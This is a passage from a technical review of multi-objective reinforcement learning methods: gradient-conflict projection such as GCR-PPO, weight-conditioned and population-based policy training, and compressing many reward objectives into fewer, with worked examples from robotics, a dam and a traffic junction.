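That last result is worrying if the regulariser protects something. Munn and colleagues count torque and joint-limit penalties as regularisers, so their rule puts task progress ahead of protecting the joints, the reverse of a safety-first order. Projection was used earlier in classical robot control, where engineers could give top priority to balance or obstacle avoidance. A GCR-PPO user could label a safety term as part of the task, much as the reward table in *VB-Com* lists collisions under task rewards and hardware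 protection under regularisation. But safety and speed would then have equal priority when their gradients conflict. To put safety first, the user would have to swap the two levels or add a third.

The protection is also weaker with many terms than with two. After removing a regulariser's conflict with one task term, the algorithm may project the regulariser's gradient again to remove its conflict with a second. If the two task terms conflict with each other, the second projection can bring back some of the conflict with the first term.

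### Results on robot tasks

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 tasks from Isaac Lab, Nvidia's library of simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs per method on each. They measured the gain by symmetric percentage change, which for a baseline reward a and a new reward b is

2(b − a) / (a + b)

GCR-PPO had the higher average reward on 10 of the 13 tasks, with a mean gain of 4.6%. Four of the improvements were individually statistically significant. One of the three losses was too, on a task where a four-legged robot crosses rough ground.

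Most of the average gain comes from two tasks. The reward rose from 277 to 330 on Humanoid, and from 23.45 to 33.06 on a task in which the two-legged robot Digit has to walk and use its arms. The mean gain on the other eleven tasks is only about 0.6%. The Digit runs also varied more with GCR-PPO, with a standard deviation of 11.4 compared with 3.8 for PPO.

The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict, with a rank correlation of 0.736 across the 13 tasks. This supports the proposed explanation, since GCR-PPO should make little difference where the gradients already agree. Digit averaged about 31 conflicting pairs of gradients at any one time during training, but no other task averaged more than five, so the Isaac Lab evidence for heavy conflict among many terms comes from one robot.

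Isaac Lab's rewards had already been tuned to work well with PPO, so Munn and colleagues also built tests with less carefully tuned rewards. They added up to four objectives to a humanoid running task and up to six to a humanoid throwing task. Each added objective gave the robot a fixed bonus for meeting a condition, such as keeping its hips within a certain range of heights. They chose the objectives and ranges at random to create many versions of each task.

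GCR-PPO beat the PPO baseline on all 74 running configurations in the paper's breakdown and on 73 of the 99 throwing configurations. The mean gain was 79.7% for running but only 2.6% for throwing. PPO typically learned to run but not in the requested style, while GCR-PPO learned a fast gait with long strides and low hips. Under the paper's formula, a 79.7% gain on a single task would mean about 2.3 times the baseline reward. The paper mentions gains of "up to +542%", but the formula cannot give more than 200% when both rewards are positive.

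The 9.5% gain in the abstract is an equally weighted average over the 13 Isaac Lab tasks and these two. The running task alone contributes 5.3 of the 9.5 percentage points.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers removed parts of it:

| Version | Isaac Lab | Humanoid Running | Full-Body Throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +79.7% | +2.6% |
| Projection without priorities | +4.8% | +30.5% | −65.0% |

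The priority rule made no real difference on Isaac Lab but was decisive on the custom tasks. A third version, with separate critic outputs and no projection, gained 2.1% on Isaac Lab, nearly half of the full method's improvement, but lost 12% on the custom tasks.

The extra computation added up to 54%, or about 47 minutes, to training time. Resolving conflicts accounted for nearly all of this increase, and tasks with many reward terms slowed down the most.

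All of these scores are totals, so a safety-related penalty could have got worse on Digit even though the total rose. The method also produces only one policy for each set of weights, and Munn and colleagues state that it does not guarantee a policy on the Pareto front.

### Whether a tuned sum would do as well

An older result gives some reason to doubt gains of this kind. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply adding up the losses, including on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. Once the plain sum had some standard improvements, such as more careful scaling of rewards and a larger store of past experience, none of the gradient methods beat it significantly. On the 50 tasks, a training run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

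Kurin and colleagues studied one network learning many separate tasks, rather than one task with many rewards. Their finding is still relevant to Humanoid Running, where GCR-PPO gained most. Munn and colleagues suggest the gain was so large because that task lacks the careful reward shaping of the Isaac Lab tasks. They compared the methods with the same reward weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain an engineer could have achieved by tuning the weights for ordinary PPO.

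A long gradient can also dominate the update when it agrees in direction with a shorter one. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) reports measurements from a robot that has to stay upright while it navigates. The balance and navigation gradients conflicted in 28% to 32% of updates, whether the robot was tilting a little or a lot. But at small tilts the balance gradient was on average 36 times as long as the navigation gradient, while at larger tilts it was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as long. Projection doesn't correct such an imbalance when the gradients agree.

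The imbalance can make training fail. Peri and colleagues tried a task-first version of PCGrad that, like GCR-PPO, changes only the lower-priority gradient and only when there is a conflict. On four simulated humanoid tasks it earned almost no reward, and the robot fell over with its motors barely working. The researchers suspect that the energy gradient was too large. GCR-PPO may avoid this problem because its hand-set weights keep most penalties small.

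Their own method, PEGrad, always projects the energy gradient to be at right angles to the task gradient and limits its length to that of the task gradient. In simulation, it cut energy use by 64% with comparable task performance. A real four-legged robot drew about 20% less current when walking with the PEGrad policy than with the best policy they could get by tuning the weight, and about the same current when standing still. PEGrad handles two objectives, and Peri and colleagues had trouble combining it with the usual list of style penalties. One policy raised the robot's body as high as it could to save torque, which forced it to take short, rapid steps. They suggest applying the projection repeatedly down a ranked list of objectives, but leave this to future work.

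*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) aims to make a robot's actions less jerky by projecting gradients only when they conflict and explicitly controlling the gradient's length. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method scored 3,078 with the projection and 317 without it. On five of six tasks, it also produced smoother actions than agents trained with any of 20 fixed weights on the smoothness term, which is good evidence that it does something a fixed weight cannot. However, a well-chosen fixed weight did better than several specialised smoothing methods.

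The Hopper results also show that a priority rule may guarantee little over a whole training run. DAMPER never changes the gradient of the main reward, but its return was still about 15% below the 3,604 scored by the agent without smoothing. The mathematical guarantee covers only a single small step with the critic held fixed, while training takes many steps and the critic keeps changing.

*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to keeping rewards separate. The researchers trained a humanoid on one task reward and five style rewards, and varied when the algorithm combined them. The policy took the style weights as an input, so a user could change them later. Adding the rewards at the start gave a task score of 0.76, compared with 0.39 for PCGrad, and about three times PCGrad's hypervolume. With five or six objectives, tripling the hypervolume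 is equivalent to a gain of roughly 20–25% on each.

With PCGrad, changing the weight on one style affected the other styles less. They shifted by 0.11 on average, against 0.29 for the early sum. But a version without projection that also kept the rewards separate for most of the update scored almost the same as PCGrad, so the projection itself seems to have added little. In a second simulator the early sum no longer had the larger hypervolume, though Huang and colleagues did not test PCGrad there. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the comparison did not include the task-first rule.

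### Policies that no weights find

Better gradients help an agent reach the best policy for a given set of weights, but they don't help when no weights make the desired policy the best one, as with the balanced policy (4, 4) earlier.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums on a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose Pareto front has ten points. They trained an agent with each of 11 weightings and repeated the experiment ten times. The weightings led to only two policies on the front, one that takes the nearest treasure and one that takes the farthest. These two policies alone reach 97% of the true front's hypervolume, so that metric barely reflects the eight missing points.

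The researchers also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an action by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point z:

maxᵢ wᵢ |Qᵢ − zᵢ|

Qᵢ is the estimated future return on objective i, and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. In principle this can find balanced policies that a weighted sum misses, but it found only three of the ten points. One likely reason is that Qᵢ covers only future rewards, which causes the difficulty with the minimum utility described earlier.

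Pareto Q-learning, which stores sets of undominated returns and needs no weights, found nine of the ten points. However, it keeps a table entry for every action in every state, and the table became too large for the study's second environment, a grid of four rooms with three objectives. There the weighted sum outperformed Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71 to 49. Even so, 64 weightings produced only about a dozen different solutions.

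*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the two lines of work. Its algorithm uses a smoothed version of the Chebyshev score and applies PCGrad to the gradients of the separate objectives. It also tracks the share of gradient pairs that conflict and uses it to adjust the amount of smoothing during training.

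## Training policies for every possible weighting

An agent trained on one weighted sum of the objectives needs retraining whenever the weights change. Multi-policy methods do this training in advance. Some train a single network that takes the weights as an input, while others train a population of policies and pick the best one once a user supplies the weights.

### One network with the weights as an input

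A weight-conditioned network receives the weights together with its observation of the situation. If the agent has a small set of actions, the network usually estimates a vector for each one:

Q(s, a, w) = (Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_d)

Qᵢ is the expected future total on objective i if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as it would for weights w. The agent picks the action with the largest w·Q(s, a, w). Ten objectives add only ten inputs to the network and ten outputs per action, so the network hardly grows with d, but it is difficult to train it to estimate Q accurately for every w.

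The simplest learning rule moves Q(s, a, w) towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′ under the same weights. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced the envelope method, which also considers predictions for other weights. Its target is

y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′) over all a′ and w′

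Suppose the weights w are (0.5, 0.5) and the network predicts a future return of (4, 4) for them. For weights of (0.9, 0.1), it predicts (9, 1) from the same state. Under the original weights, the second return is worth 5 and the first is worth 4, so the update uses (9, 1). What the network learns for one weighting therefore improves its predictions for others.

No program can search every w′, so in practice the method compares a sample of weightings. With two objectives, a few dozen weightings cover the range closely, but with ten, the sample is unlikely to include one close to the most useful weighting. The update then loses some of its advantage over the simple rule.

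The agent also needs weightings to train on. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) draws one at random at the start of each episode, with all weightings equally likely. With ten objectives, only about two in 1,000 episodes put more than half the weight on safety. Many algorithms can reuse a stored step under other weights, because the stored reward is a vector. But reusing steps doesn't give the agent experience of situations that only a safety-focused policy would reach.

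### A population of policies

In the other design, a program stores each policy with its return vector and picks the policy with the highest weighted sum. The user can also look at the returns before choosing. The main problem during training is deciding which policy to train next, and for which weights.

Prediction-guided MORL (PG-MORL; Xu and colleagues, 2020) fits a model that predicts how further training would change each policy's returns. It then trains the combinations of policy and weights that should improve the Pareto front most. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that finding the exact best combinations takes time proportional to N^(d−2), where N is the number of policies considered in each round and d is the number of objectives. With six policies, this factor is 6 for three objectives and about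 1.7 million for ten.

GPI-LS, short for "generalised policy improvement with linear support", chooses weights by geometry. Alegre and colleagues introduced it in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023). Generalised policy improvement is a way of combining policies that the agent has already learned. If qᵢ(s, a) is the vector of future returns under policy i, the agent takes

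the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ w·qᵢ(s, a)

The agent can therefore use one policy to choose its action in one state and another policy in the next. If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as any of the original policies for the weights w.

Linear support is a method for choosing which weights to train on. For example, if two policies are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), the graph of the best available utility against the weight on the first objective is a V with its corner at 0.5, where the utility is 5. A new policy worth (7, 7) would add 2 at the corner but only 1 at a weight of 0.6. The largest possible improvement is always at a corner, so if an exact learner finds no improvement at any corner, there is none at any other weight. This is a good reason to skip most of the weight grid.

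But the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of objectives. Fifty policies give at most 51 corners with two objectives, counting the ends of the range. With ten objectives, the geometric upper limit is about 3.8 million, though real sets of policies may have far fewer.

C-MORL, Liu and colleagues' own method, avoids this search. It trains a few policies on fixed weights, then looks for gaps in the front. For each policy it adds up the distances between that policy's neighbours on every objective, and it selects the policies with the most space around them. Starting from each selected policy, it improves one objective l at a time while holding floors under the others:

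maximise G_l(π), subject to Gᵢ(π) ≥ βGᵢ(π_prev) for every i other than l

G is the expected return, π_prev is the policy from the previous step, and β is usually 0.9. The algorithm enforces the floors approximately, by adding a logarithmic term that falls steeply as an objective approaches its floor.

These floors help the algorithm explore the front but aren't safety limits. Each floor is relative to the return at the previous step, so ten steps could in principle lower an objective to 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its starting value. The formula also assumes positive returns. If an objective's return is −100, its floor is −90, which the current policy already misses.

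With six selected policies and nine objectives, C-MORL does 54 constrained improvement runs per round, and ten objectives would raise this to 60. Its running time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, though the front it has to cover may grow much faster.

Storing the policies causes a similar problem. *GraphAllocBench* points out that a large population takes a lot of computation and memory, and that closely spaced solutions become difficult to maintain with many objectives. Two hundred policies can divide a two-objective front into 200 steps. A ten-objective front can have nine dimensions, and the same policies then provide fewer than two steps along each dimension, since 1.8^9 is about 200.

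### Searching without weights

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) also uses floors, but doesn't assume that users have weighted-sum utilities. The method, from *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024), starts with a box that contains every possible trade-off. IPRO picks a point in the box and uses a learning algorithm to look for a policy that beats it on every objective. If the algorithm finds one, IPRO discards the trade-offs that the new policy dominates and those that would dominate it. If the algorithm fails, IPRO discards every trade-off that beats the point on all objectives.

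The remaining region gives an upper limit on how far any undiscovered policy can be from the current set. A weight grid gives no such limit. The limit holds only if the learner reliably finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Neural networks may fail to do this, so IPRO includes a procedure for correcting earlier mistakes.

If the range of each objective divides into k steps of the size the user will tolerate, IPRO needs at most

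k^d − (k − 1)^d

searches. For k = 10, this is 19 with two objectives, 3,439 with four and about 6.5 billion with ten.

The experiments don't show IPRO getting worse as objectives are added, although this limit is the basis for saying that it does. Röpke and colleagues tested it on two, three and four objectives and measured the largest gap between the learned set and the best front found by any method. On the two-objective Deep Sea Treasure problem, two of the three versions of IPRO found the whole front in every run, including policies that no weighted sum picks. With three objectives, the best version had an average gap of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for GPI-LS and the envelope method. With four, it had the smallest gap, 2.84, compared with 8.5 for GPI-LS. The environment also changed with the number of objectives, so these results can't isolate the effect of d.

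### Nine objectives in one building

Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison. Their agent controls the heating in a commercial building with 23 zones and has three goals: keep temperatures close to what the occupants want, spend little on energy and avoid sudden changes in power use. A second version keeps the same building and available actions but scores each goal separately on each of the three floors, which makes nine objectives.

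PG-MORL, GPI-LS and another population method, MORL/D, finished training with three objectives but exceeded the 100-hour limit with nine. The nine-objective runs had only 25% more training steps, so the extra objectives are probably the main cause of the slowdown. C-MORL and two weight-conditioned networks, CAPQL and Q-Pensieve, finished within the limit.

C-MORL had the highest hypervolume, 7.93 × 10³¹, compared with 7.28 × 10³¹ for Q-Pensieve and 4.29 × 10³¹ for CAPQL. Taking the ninth root of the hypervolume ratios gives C-MORL leads of about 1% and 7% per objective. Its leads in expected utility were similar, with values of about 3,500, 3,460 and 3,310 for the three methods respectively.

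However, the expected utility covers very few trade-offs. For six or nine objectives, each test weight was 0, 0.5 or 1. With nine, this leaves 45 weightings, of which nine put all the weight on one objective and 36 split it equally between two. At least seven objectives have a weight of zero in every test, so the score doesn't show how well the policies serve someone who cares about three or more objectives.

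The nine objectives may also conflict very little. A single policy that scored 3,500 on every objective would have an expected utility of 3,500 and, measured from zero, a hypervolume of 7.9 × 10³¹, almost exactly the scores of C-MORL's whole set. This comparison assumes that C-MORL's reference point is near zero, which seems likely because the other two methods' scores fit the same pattern. Each reward is a constant minus a penalty, so every policy may get a similar base score. The floors also have separate heating, so warming one may not lower the others' scores much.

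The six-objective fruit tree also needed more stored policies than the nine-objective building. Raising the limit from 50 policies to 100 or 200 changed nothing on the building, which suggests that C-MORL found at most 50 undominated policies there. On the fruit tree, the hypervolume kept rising with the limit, from 2.34 × 10⁴ with 20 policies to 3.67 × 10⁴ with 200.

### Work since 2025

Recent work has returned to using a single network. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) introduces D³PO, which uses one network conditioned on the objective weights, and reports state-of-the-art results on benchmarks with up to nine objectives. The paper also reports that D³PO beat collections of 200 networks when training experience was limited, and that it used up to 99% fewer parameters than earlier methods.

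Like GCR-PPO, D³PO is a version of PPO with a separate advantage for each objective. It applies the weights after clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set amount, often 20%, in one update. Suppose an action has an advantage of +3 for speed and −1 for safety, with equal weights. The net push is at first +1 in favour of the action, whether the weights are applied before or after clipping. Once the action's probability has risen by 20%, ordinary PPO stops pushing, but D³PO stops only the speed term, so the safety term pushes the probability back down.

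Without clipping, the order of addition would matter only because D³PO rescales each objective's advantages. Ambadkar and colleagues found conflicting gradients in 36% to 53% of training steps on robot-control benchmarks, so the method often has conflict to act on. But Huang and colleagues got a better task score on their humanoid by adding the rewards at the start, so late weighting doesn't always help.

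D³PO also tries to stop the network from ignoring its weights and behaving the same way for every user. During training, it compares the policy's action probabilities for w and for a nearby weighting w′, and adds the penalty

(KL(π(·|s, w), π(·|s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²

KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets how much they should differ for a given change in weights. That target can be wrong, because neighbouring weightings often share the same best policy. In the earlier example, (10, 0) is best for every weight above 0.5 on the first objective, but the penalty would push the policies for 0.7 and 0.75 apart.

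Štafa and colleagues modernised the network and left the learning rule mostly unchanged. Momba, their version of CAPQL, achieved 132% more hypervolume than the original on a set of simulated robot tasks, and 35% more than PG-MORL. On the task with the four-legged Ant robot, it matched PG-MORL's final result after 100,000 steps, while PG-MORL had trained for 48 million. Simply enlarging CAPQL's network didn't help.

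Much of Momba's gain came from predicting a probability distribution over returns instead of an average. Momba predicts this distribution only for the weighted sum, so the size of the prediction doesn't depend on the number of objectives. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, predict the joint distribution of all the objectives, which lets them handle utility functions other than weighted sums. With ten possible values per objective, their grid would have 100 cells for two objectives and ten billion for ten. Momba avoids this growth, but Štafa and colleagues tested it on only seven tasks, six with two objectives and one with three. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how well it would scale.

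Faster hardware makes it practical to sample more weightings. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) run many simulations at once on a graphics processor and use a hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another network. They trained a simulated humanoid on six objectives, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swinging. Their algorithm, MORLAX, was 26 to 271 times faster than older methods that use ordinary processors. But a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has about 8,400 times as many points with ten objectives as with two.

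*PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2026), a recent population method, chooses weights so that each update improves all the objectives together, then fine-tunes the policies to fill gaps in the Pareto front.

Most of these experiments test the agent in the environment where it trained. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) varied the starting conditions and the way the environment responds to actions. Each variation can have its own Pareto front, so the agent has to cover many weightings in many environments. The paper rescaled every objective, then scored each agent by dividing its hypervolume by that of the best known front, and found that leading algorithms generalised poorly. With many objectives, this ratio would exaggerate small shortfalls as well as small gains.

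### The largest tests

The table gives the largest number of objectives on which researchers tried each method, including runs that didn't finish.

| Method | Most objectives | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope method | 16 | Served as a baseline for a method that compresses traffic objectives; on six, its expected utility was 6.15, against 6.53 for C-MORL |
| CAPQL | 9 | Finished, with 46% less hypervolume than C-MORL |
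| Q-Pensieve | 9 | Finished, with 8% less hypervolume than C-MORL |
| PG-MORL | 9 | Exceeded 100 hours; finished with three |
| GPI-LS | 9 | Exceeded 100 hours; finished with six on the fruit tree, and also stopped at six in Michailidis and colleagues' transport study |
| C-MORL | 9 | Best scores in Liu and colleagues' comparison, on weightings of one or two objectives |
| IPRO | 4 | Smallest gap among the methods that Röpke and colleagues compared |
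| D³PO | 9 | Ambadkar and colleagues report state-of-the-art results |
| MORLAX | 6 | Trained a humanoid in simulation |
| Momba | 3 | Beat CAPQL and PG-MORL overall on tasks with two or three objectives |
| Weight-conditioned agent in *GraphAllocBench* | 20 | Fairly stable performance, but each objective depended on its own product |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the same method can do well in one paper and badly in another. On Minecart, a mining task with three objectives, Liu and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 199 for the envelope method and 605 for GPI-LS. Röpke and colleagues, however, found the same average gap for both methods. Differences in tuning, training time and measures could each explain the disagreement.

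The table shows that several methods can train on nine objectives, and that C-MORL works fairly well for users who care about one or two of them. It doesn't show that any method covers the trade-offs among ten objectives that all conflict, unless someone first reduces the number of objectives or restricts which policies count. The twenty-objective result comes closest, but its objectives are unusually simple. Pareto conditioned networks, which take a desired return instead of weights, are another way to handle ten objectives, and Michailidis and colleagues combine them with a fairness rule that narrows the set of policies.

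## Compressing sixteen objectives into four

Objectives that rise and fall together don't all need a separate reward. If two lanes at a junction always get a green light at the same time, their waiting times will usually be similar, and an agent that receives only their average loses little information. Reward dimension reduction uses this overlap to replace a long list of rewards with a shorter one, so a multi-policy method has far fewer trade-offs to learn.

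### Ten objectives at a Japanese dam

In *A dimensionality reduction approach for Many-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Giuliani, Galelli and Soncini-Sessa developed their 2011 proposal and applied the idea to Tono Dam in western Japan. In their model, a policy sets the daily release of water from each of two depths. The ten objectives cover the water level, algae, sediment, two measures of downstream temperature and five measures of irrigation shortage.

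The researchers first simulated 100 random release schedules and recorded all ten results for each. Some objectives were nearly duplicates. The two temperature measures had a correlation of 0.88, as did the two year-round irrigation measures. Others conflicted, because large releases flush out the nutrients that feed algae but also lower the lake.

The usual tool for summarising correlated numbers is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few weighted combinations that capture as much of the variation as possible. Some of its coefficients can be negative, however, so improving a combination may mean making one of the original objectives worse. Giuliani and colleagues therefore used a non-negative version, which chooses a table of coefficients P to

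maximise ½‖PᵀG‖² − (α/4)‖I − PᵀP‖², with no negative entries in P

G holds the simulation results. The first term measures how much variation the components capture, the second penalises overlap between components, and α sets the balance between the two. Five components captured 77% of the variation. The table lists every coefficient above 0.2.

| Component | Objectives and coefficients |
|---|---|
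| 1 | Irrigation: plain deficit 0.60, summer deficit 0.57, squared deficit 0.56 |
| 2 | Temperature: plain difference 0.63, squared difference 0.61; algae 0.48 |
| 3 | Irrigation deficit in May 0.99 |
| 4 | Irrigation deficit in winter 1.00 |
| 5 | Sediment 0.93, water level 0.38 |

The researchers trained policies for 36 weightings of these components and compared them with 36 policies from an earlier study, which had simply picked five of the ten objectives. The policies trained on the components did better on algae, temperature and the irrigation deficits in winter and May. The earlier study had used the squared deficit to represent all irrigation, but the squared deficit has a correlation of only 0.13 with the winter deficit.

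The compressed version did worse on water level. The fifth component combines water level with sediment, although the two are almost uncorrelated in the random simulations and conflict in the trained policies. Combining them imposes a fixed trade-off, so even a user who puts all the weight on that component gives sediment more than twice the coefficient of water level. Giuliani and colleagues warn that aggregation can favour some objectives in ways that decision-makers cannot know beforehand.

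Each policy took about 20 hours to design and simulate, so 36 policies took 30 days. Choosing weightings the same way for the original ten objectives would require 1,033 policies and 2.4 years of computing. The study shows that compressing ten objectives can work better than discarding five, but because of this computing time, it does not show how close the result comes to a solution of the full problem.

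### Learning the compression during training

Giuliani and colleagues fixed their components before training, using data from random releases. This can mislead, because objectives that move together under bad policies may conflict under good ones. At a badly run junction, for example, a better policy shortens all the queues, but once the policy is efficient, a longer green light for one lane means a longer red light for another.

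Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the compression while the agent trains. Their method multiplies the reward vector r by a matrix A:

compressed reward = Ar

For sixteen rewards compressed into four, A has four rows and sixteen columns. Every entry is positive and each row adds up to 1, so each compressed reward is a weighted average of all sixteen originals. A smaller example has four lanes and two compressed rewards:

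| | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First compressed reward | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second compressed reward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the cars in the four lanes wait 2, 4, 10 and 6 minutes, r is (−2, −4, −10, −6) and the compressed reward is (−3.5, −7.5).

To find a good A, the method trains a second network, g, to reconstruct the original rewards from the compressed ones. It adjusts A and g together to reduce the average squared error:

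L = E ‖ r − g(Ar) ‖²

In the example, g has to recover four waiting times from two numbers. It can do this fairly well if lanes 1 and 2 usually have similar waits, as do lanes 3 and 4. If lane 1's wait instead rose and fell with lane 3's, training would move A towards a different grouping.

The agent learns from the compressed rewards with the envelope method and never uses the reconstruction. Its network takes four weights as input instead of sixteen.

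A neural network could probably compress the rewards more efficiently than a matrix, but a matrix A, like a weighted sum, gives the same result whether it is applied to each reward or to the total. A policy with return vector V(π) therefore has a compressed return of exactly AV(π). This generally doesn't hold for a nonlinear compression, so a policy with good compressed returns might then have poor original ones.

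### Why the compressed optimum is undominated

Park and Sung prove by contradiction that any policy on the Pareto front of the compressed problem is also on the Pareto front of the original problem.

Suppose π is undominated in the compressed problem, but some other policy π′ dominates it in the original one. Let D be the difference between their original returns:

D = V(π′) − V(π)

By the definition of dominance, no entry of D is negative and at least one is positive. The difference between their compressed returns is AD, and its i-th entry is

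aᵢ₁D₁ + aᵢ₂D₂ + … + aᵢ_dD_d

Every coefficient a is positive, so each term is zero or more and at least one is above zero, which makes the sum positive. This holds for every row, so π′ beats π on every compressed objective. That contradicts the assumption that π is undominated on those objectives, so no such π′ can exist.

The argument fails if A can have negative entries. A row such as (0.6, 0.6, −0.1, −0.1) also adds up to 1, but it rewards the agent for making cars wait in lanes 3 and 4. The agent could then prefer a policy that is worse for those lanes and no better for any other lane.

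Zero coefficients do less damage, because π′ still dominates π in the compressed problem as long as every objective has a positive coefficient in at least one row. The theorem therefore also covers the components that Giuliani and colleagues used. Strictly positive entries also help when a user gives some compressed rewards a weight of zero. At Tono Dam, a user who puts all the weight on the fifth component ignores the other eight objectives, and the resulting policy could be needlessly bad on them. With Park and Sung's matrix, every choice of weights gives every original objective some influence.

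The theorem assumes that A is fixed and that the agent finds an undominated policy in the compressed problem. In practice, a neural network finds only an approximate solution, and a policy that is nearly optimal in the compressed problem may well be dominated in the original one. So the proof rules out one way compression can fail, but it is little help in predicting how good the trained agent will be.

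### Sixteen lanes at one junction

The main experiment uses a simulated junction with sixteen lanes and a traffic light with four phases, or patterns of green lights. Each objective is the waiting time in one lane, and the method compresses these sixteen objectives into four. Park and Sung trained each method with eight random seeds, then dropped the best and worst results and averaged the other six. Dropping these results makes the averages more stable but can hide an occasional failed run.

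The table gives the hypervolumes, and its last two columns convert them to a more readable scale, taking zero waiting in every lane as the ideal. The box between the reference point and that ideal has a volume of 10,000¹⁶, or 10⁶⁴, because each of the sixteen lanes contributes a factor of 10,000.

| Method | Hypervolume (× 10⁶¹) | Share of the box | Single policy with the same hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
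| Envelope method, no compression | 4.4 | 0.44% | 71% of the way to the ideal on every lane |
| Non-negative PCA | 19.4 | 1.9% | 78% |
| Park and Sung's method | 166.9 | 16.7% | 89% |
| Park and Sung's method without positivity | 0 | 0% | None |

The score of zero means that no policy beat the reference point on all sixteen lanes. We would expect this if negative coefficients made the agent sacrifice some lanes, so the positivity condition matters in practice as well as in the proof.

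Compression multiplied the hypervolume by 37.9, a gain that is easier to interpret per lane. The sixteenth root of 37.9 is about 1.26, so the gain is equivalent to getting 26% farther from the reference point on every lane. Equivalently, the remaining distance to zero waiting falls from 29% of the range to 11%, a cut of more than 60%.

The ratio also depends heavily on the reference point. In an appendix, Park and Sung try other reference points and find a smaller gap between the methods. For the single policies in the table, doubling the reference point's distance from the ideal would cut the ratio of their hypervolumes from 38 to about 5, without changing anyone's waiting time.

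The matrix for non-negative PCA had rank one, so all four compressed rewards were multiples of the same weighted sum. Changing the weights then doesn't change which policy is best, so the method in effect has a single objective. It still scored more than four times as high as the uncompressed agent, which was supposed to learn a range of trade-offs. The uncompressed agent may therefore have done poorly largely because it hadn't learned to control traffic well under any weighting.

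Park and Sung's method scored another 8.6 times higher in hypervolume than non-negative PCA. The gain could come from a wider choice of policies or from better policies that all resemble each other, and hypervolume alone isn't enough to tell which. A policy trained on the plain average of the sixteen rewards would be a useful benchmark because it offers no choice of trade-off.

Compression may also matter more at a junction than in some other problems. One traffic light controls all the lanes, so the lanes' rewards are much more interdependent than those for the separate products in *GraphAllocBench*, where performance held up without compression.

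Compression also helped when Park and Sung tested a lunar lander with only five objectives. It raised the hypervolume from 3.1 × 10⁷ to 25.6 × 10⁷, a factor of 8.3. The fifth root of 8.3 is about 1.53, so the gain per objective was about 53%, twice the figure for the junction, even though the ratio of hypervolumes was much smaller.

### The trade-offs that compression removes

The theorem guarantees that the policies it covers are undominated. It doesn't guarantee that they include the policy a particular user wants.

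In the four-lane example, consider two policies with these returns:

| | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 4 | First compressed return | Second compressed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | −1 | −9 | −5 | −5 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Policy Y | −4 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −4.55 | −4.95 |

Neither policy dominates the other in the original problem, because X is better for lane 1 and Y is better for lane 2. Someone who cares mainly about lane 1, perhaps because it leads to a hospital, would choose X. But Y is better on both compressed returns, so no agent that maximises a weighted sum of them will prefer X.

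The reason is that a weighting of the compressed rewards corresponds to only certain weightings of the lanes. If the user gives the compressed rewards weights u, the effective weights on the original objectives are

w = Aᵀu

This is a mixture of the rows of A. In the example, lanes 1 and 2 always get equal weight, at most 0.45 each.

Sixteen weights that add up to 1 can vary in fifteen independent directions, but the weightings reachable by mixing the four rows of A vary in at most three. No mixture can put all the weight on one lane, because every entry of A is positive. If the four rows roughly divided the lanes into four equal groups, no lane could get much more than a quarter of the total weight.

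How much this matters depends on the junction. If four lanes always get a green light together and have similar traffic, a policy that is good for the group is good for each lane, and few users would miss the lost trade-offs. The four signal phases make four such groups plausible here. But the compression is learned only from the correlations, so it would miss an ambulance route or school crossing that gives one lane a different priority without changing them.

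Park and Sung acknowledge a related limitation, that someone has to map a user's preferences into the learned space. If the user's sixteen weights are not a mixture of the rows, the mapping can only be approximate. The paper's appendix also reports the expected utility metric, but this is an average, so it can hide poor results for a user who cares mainly about one lane.

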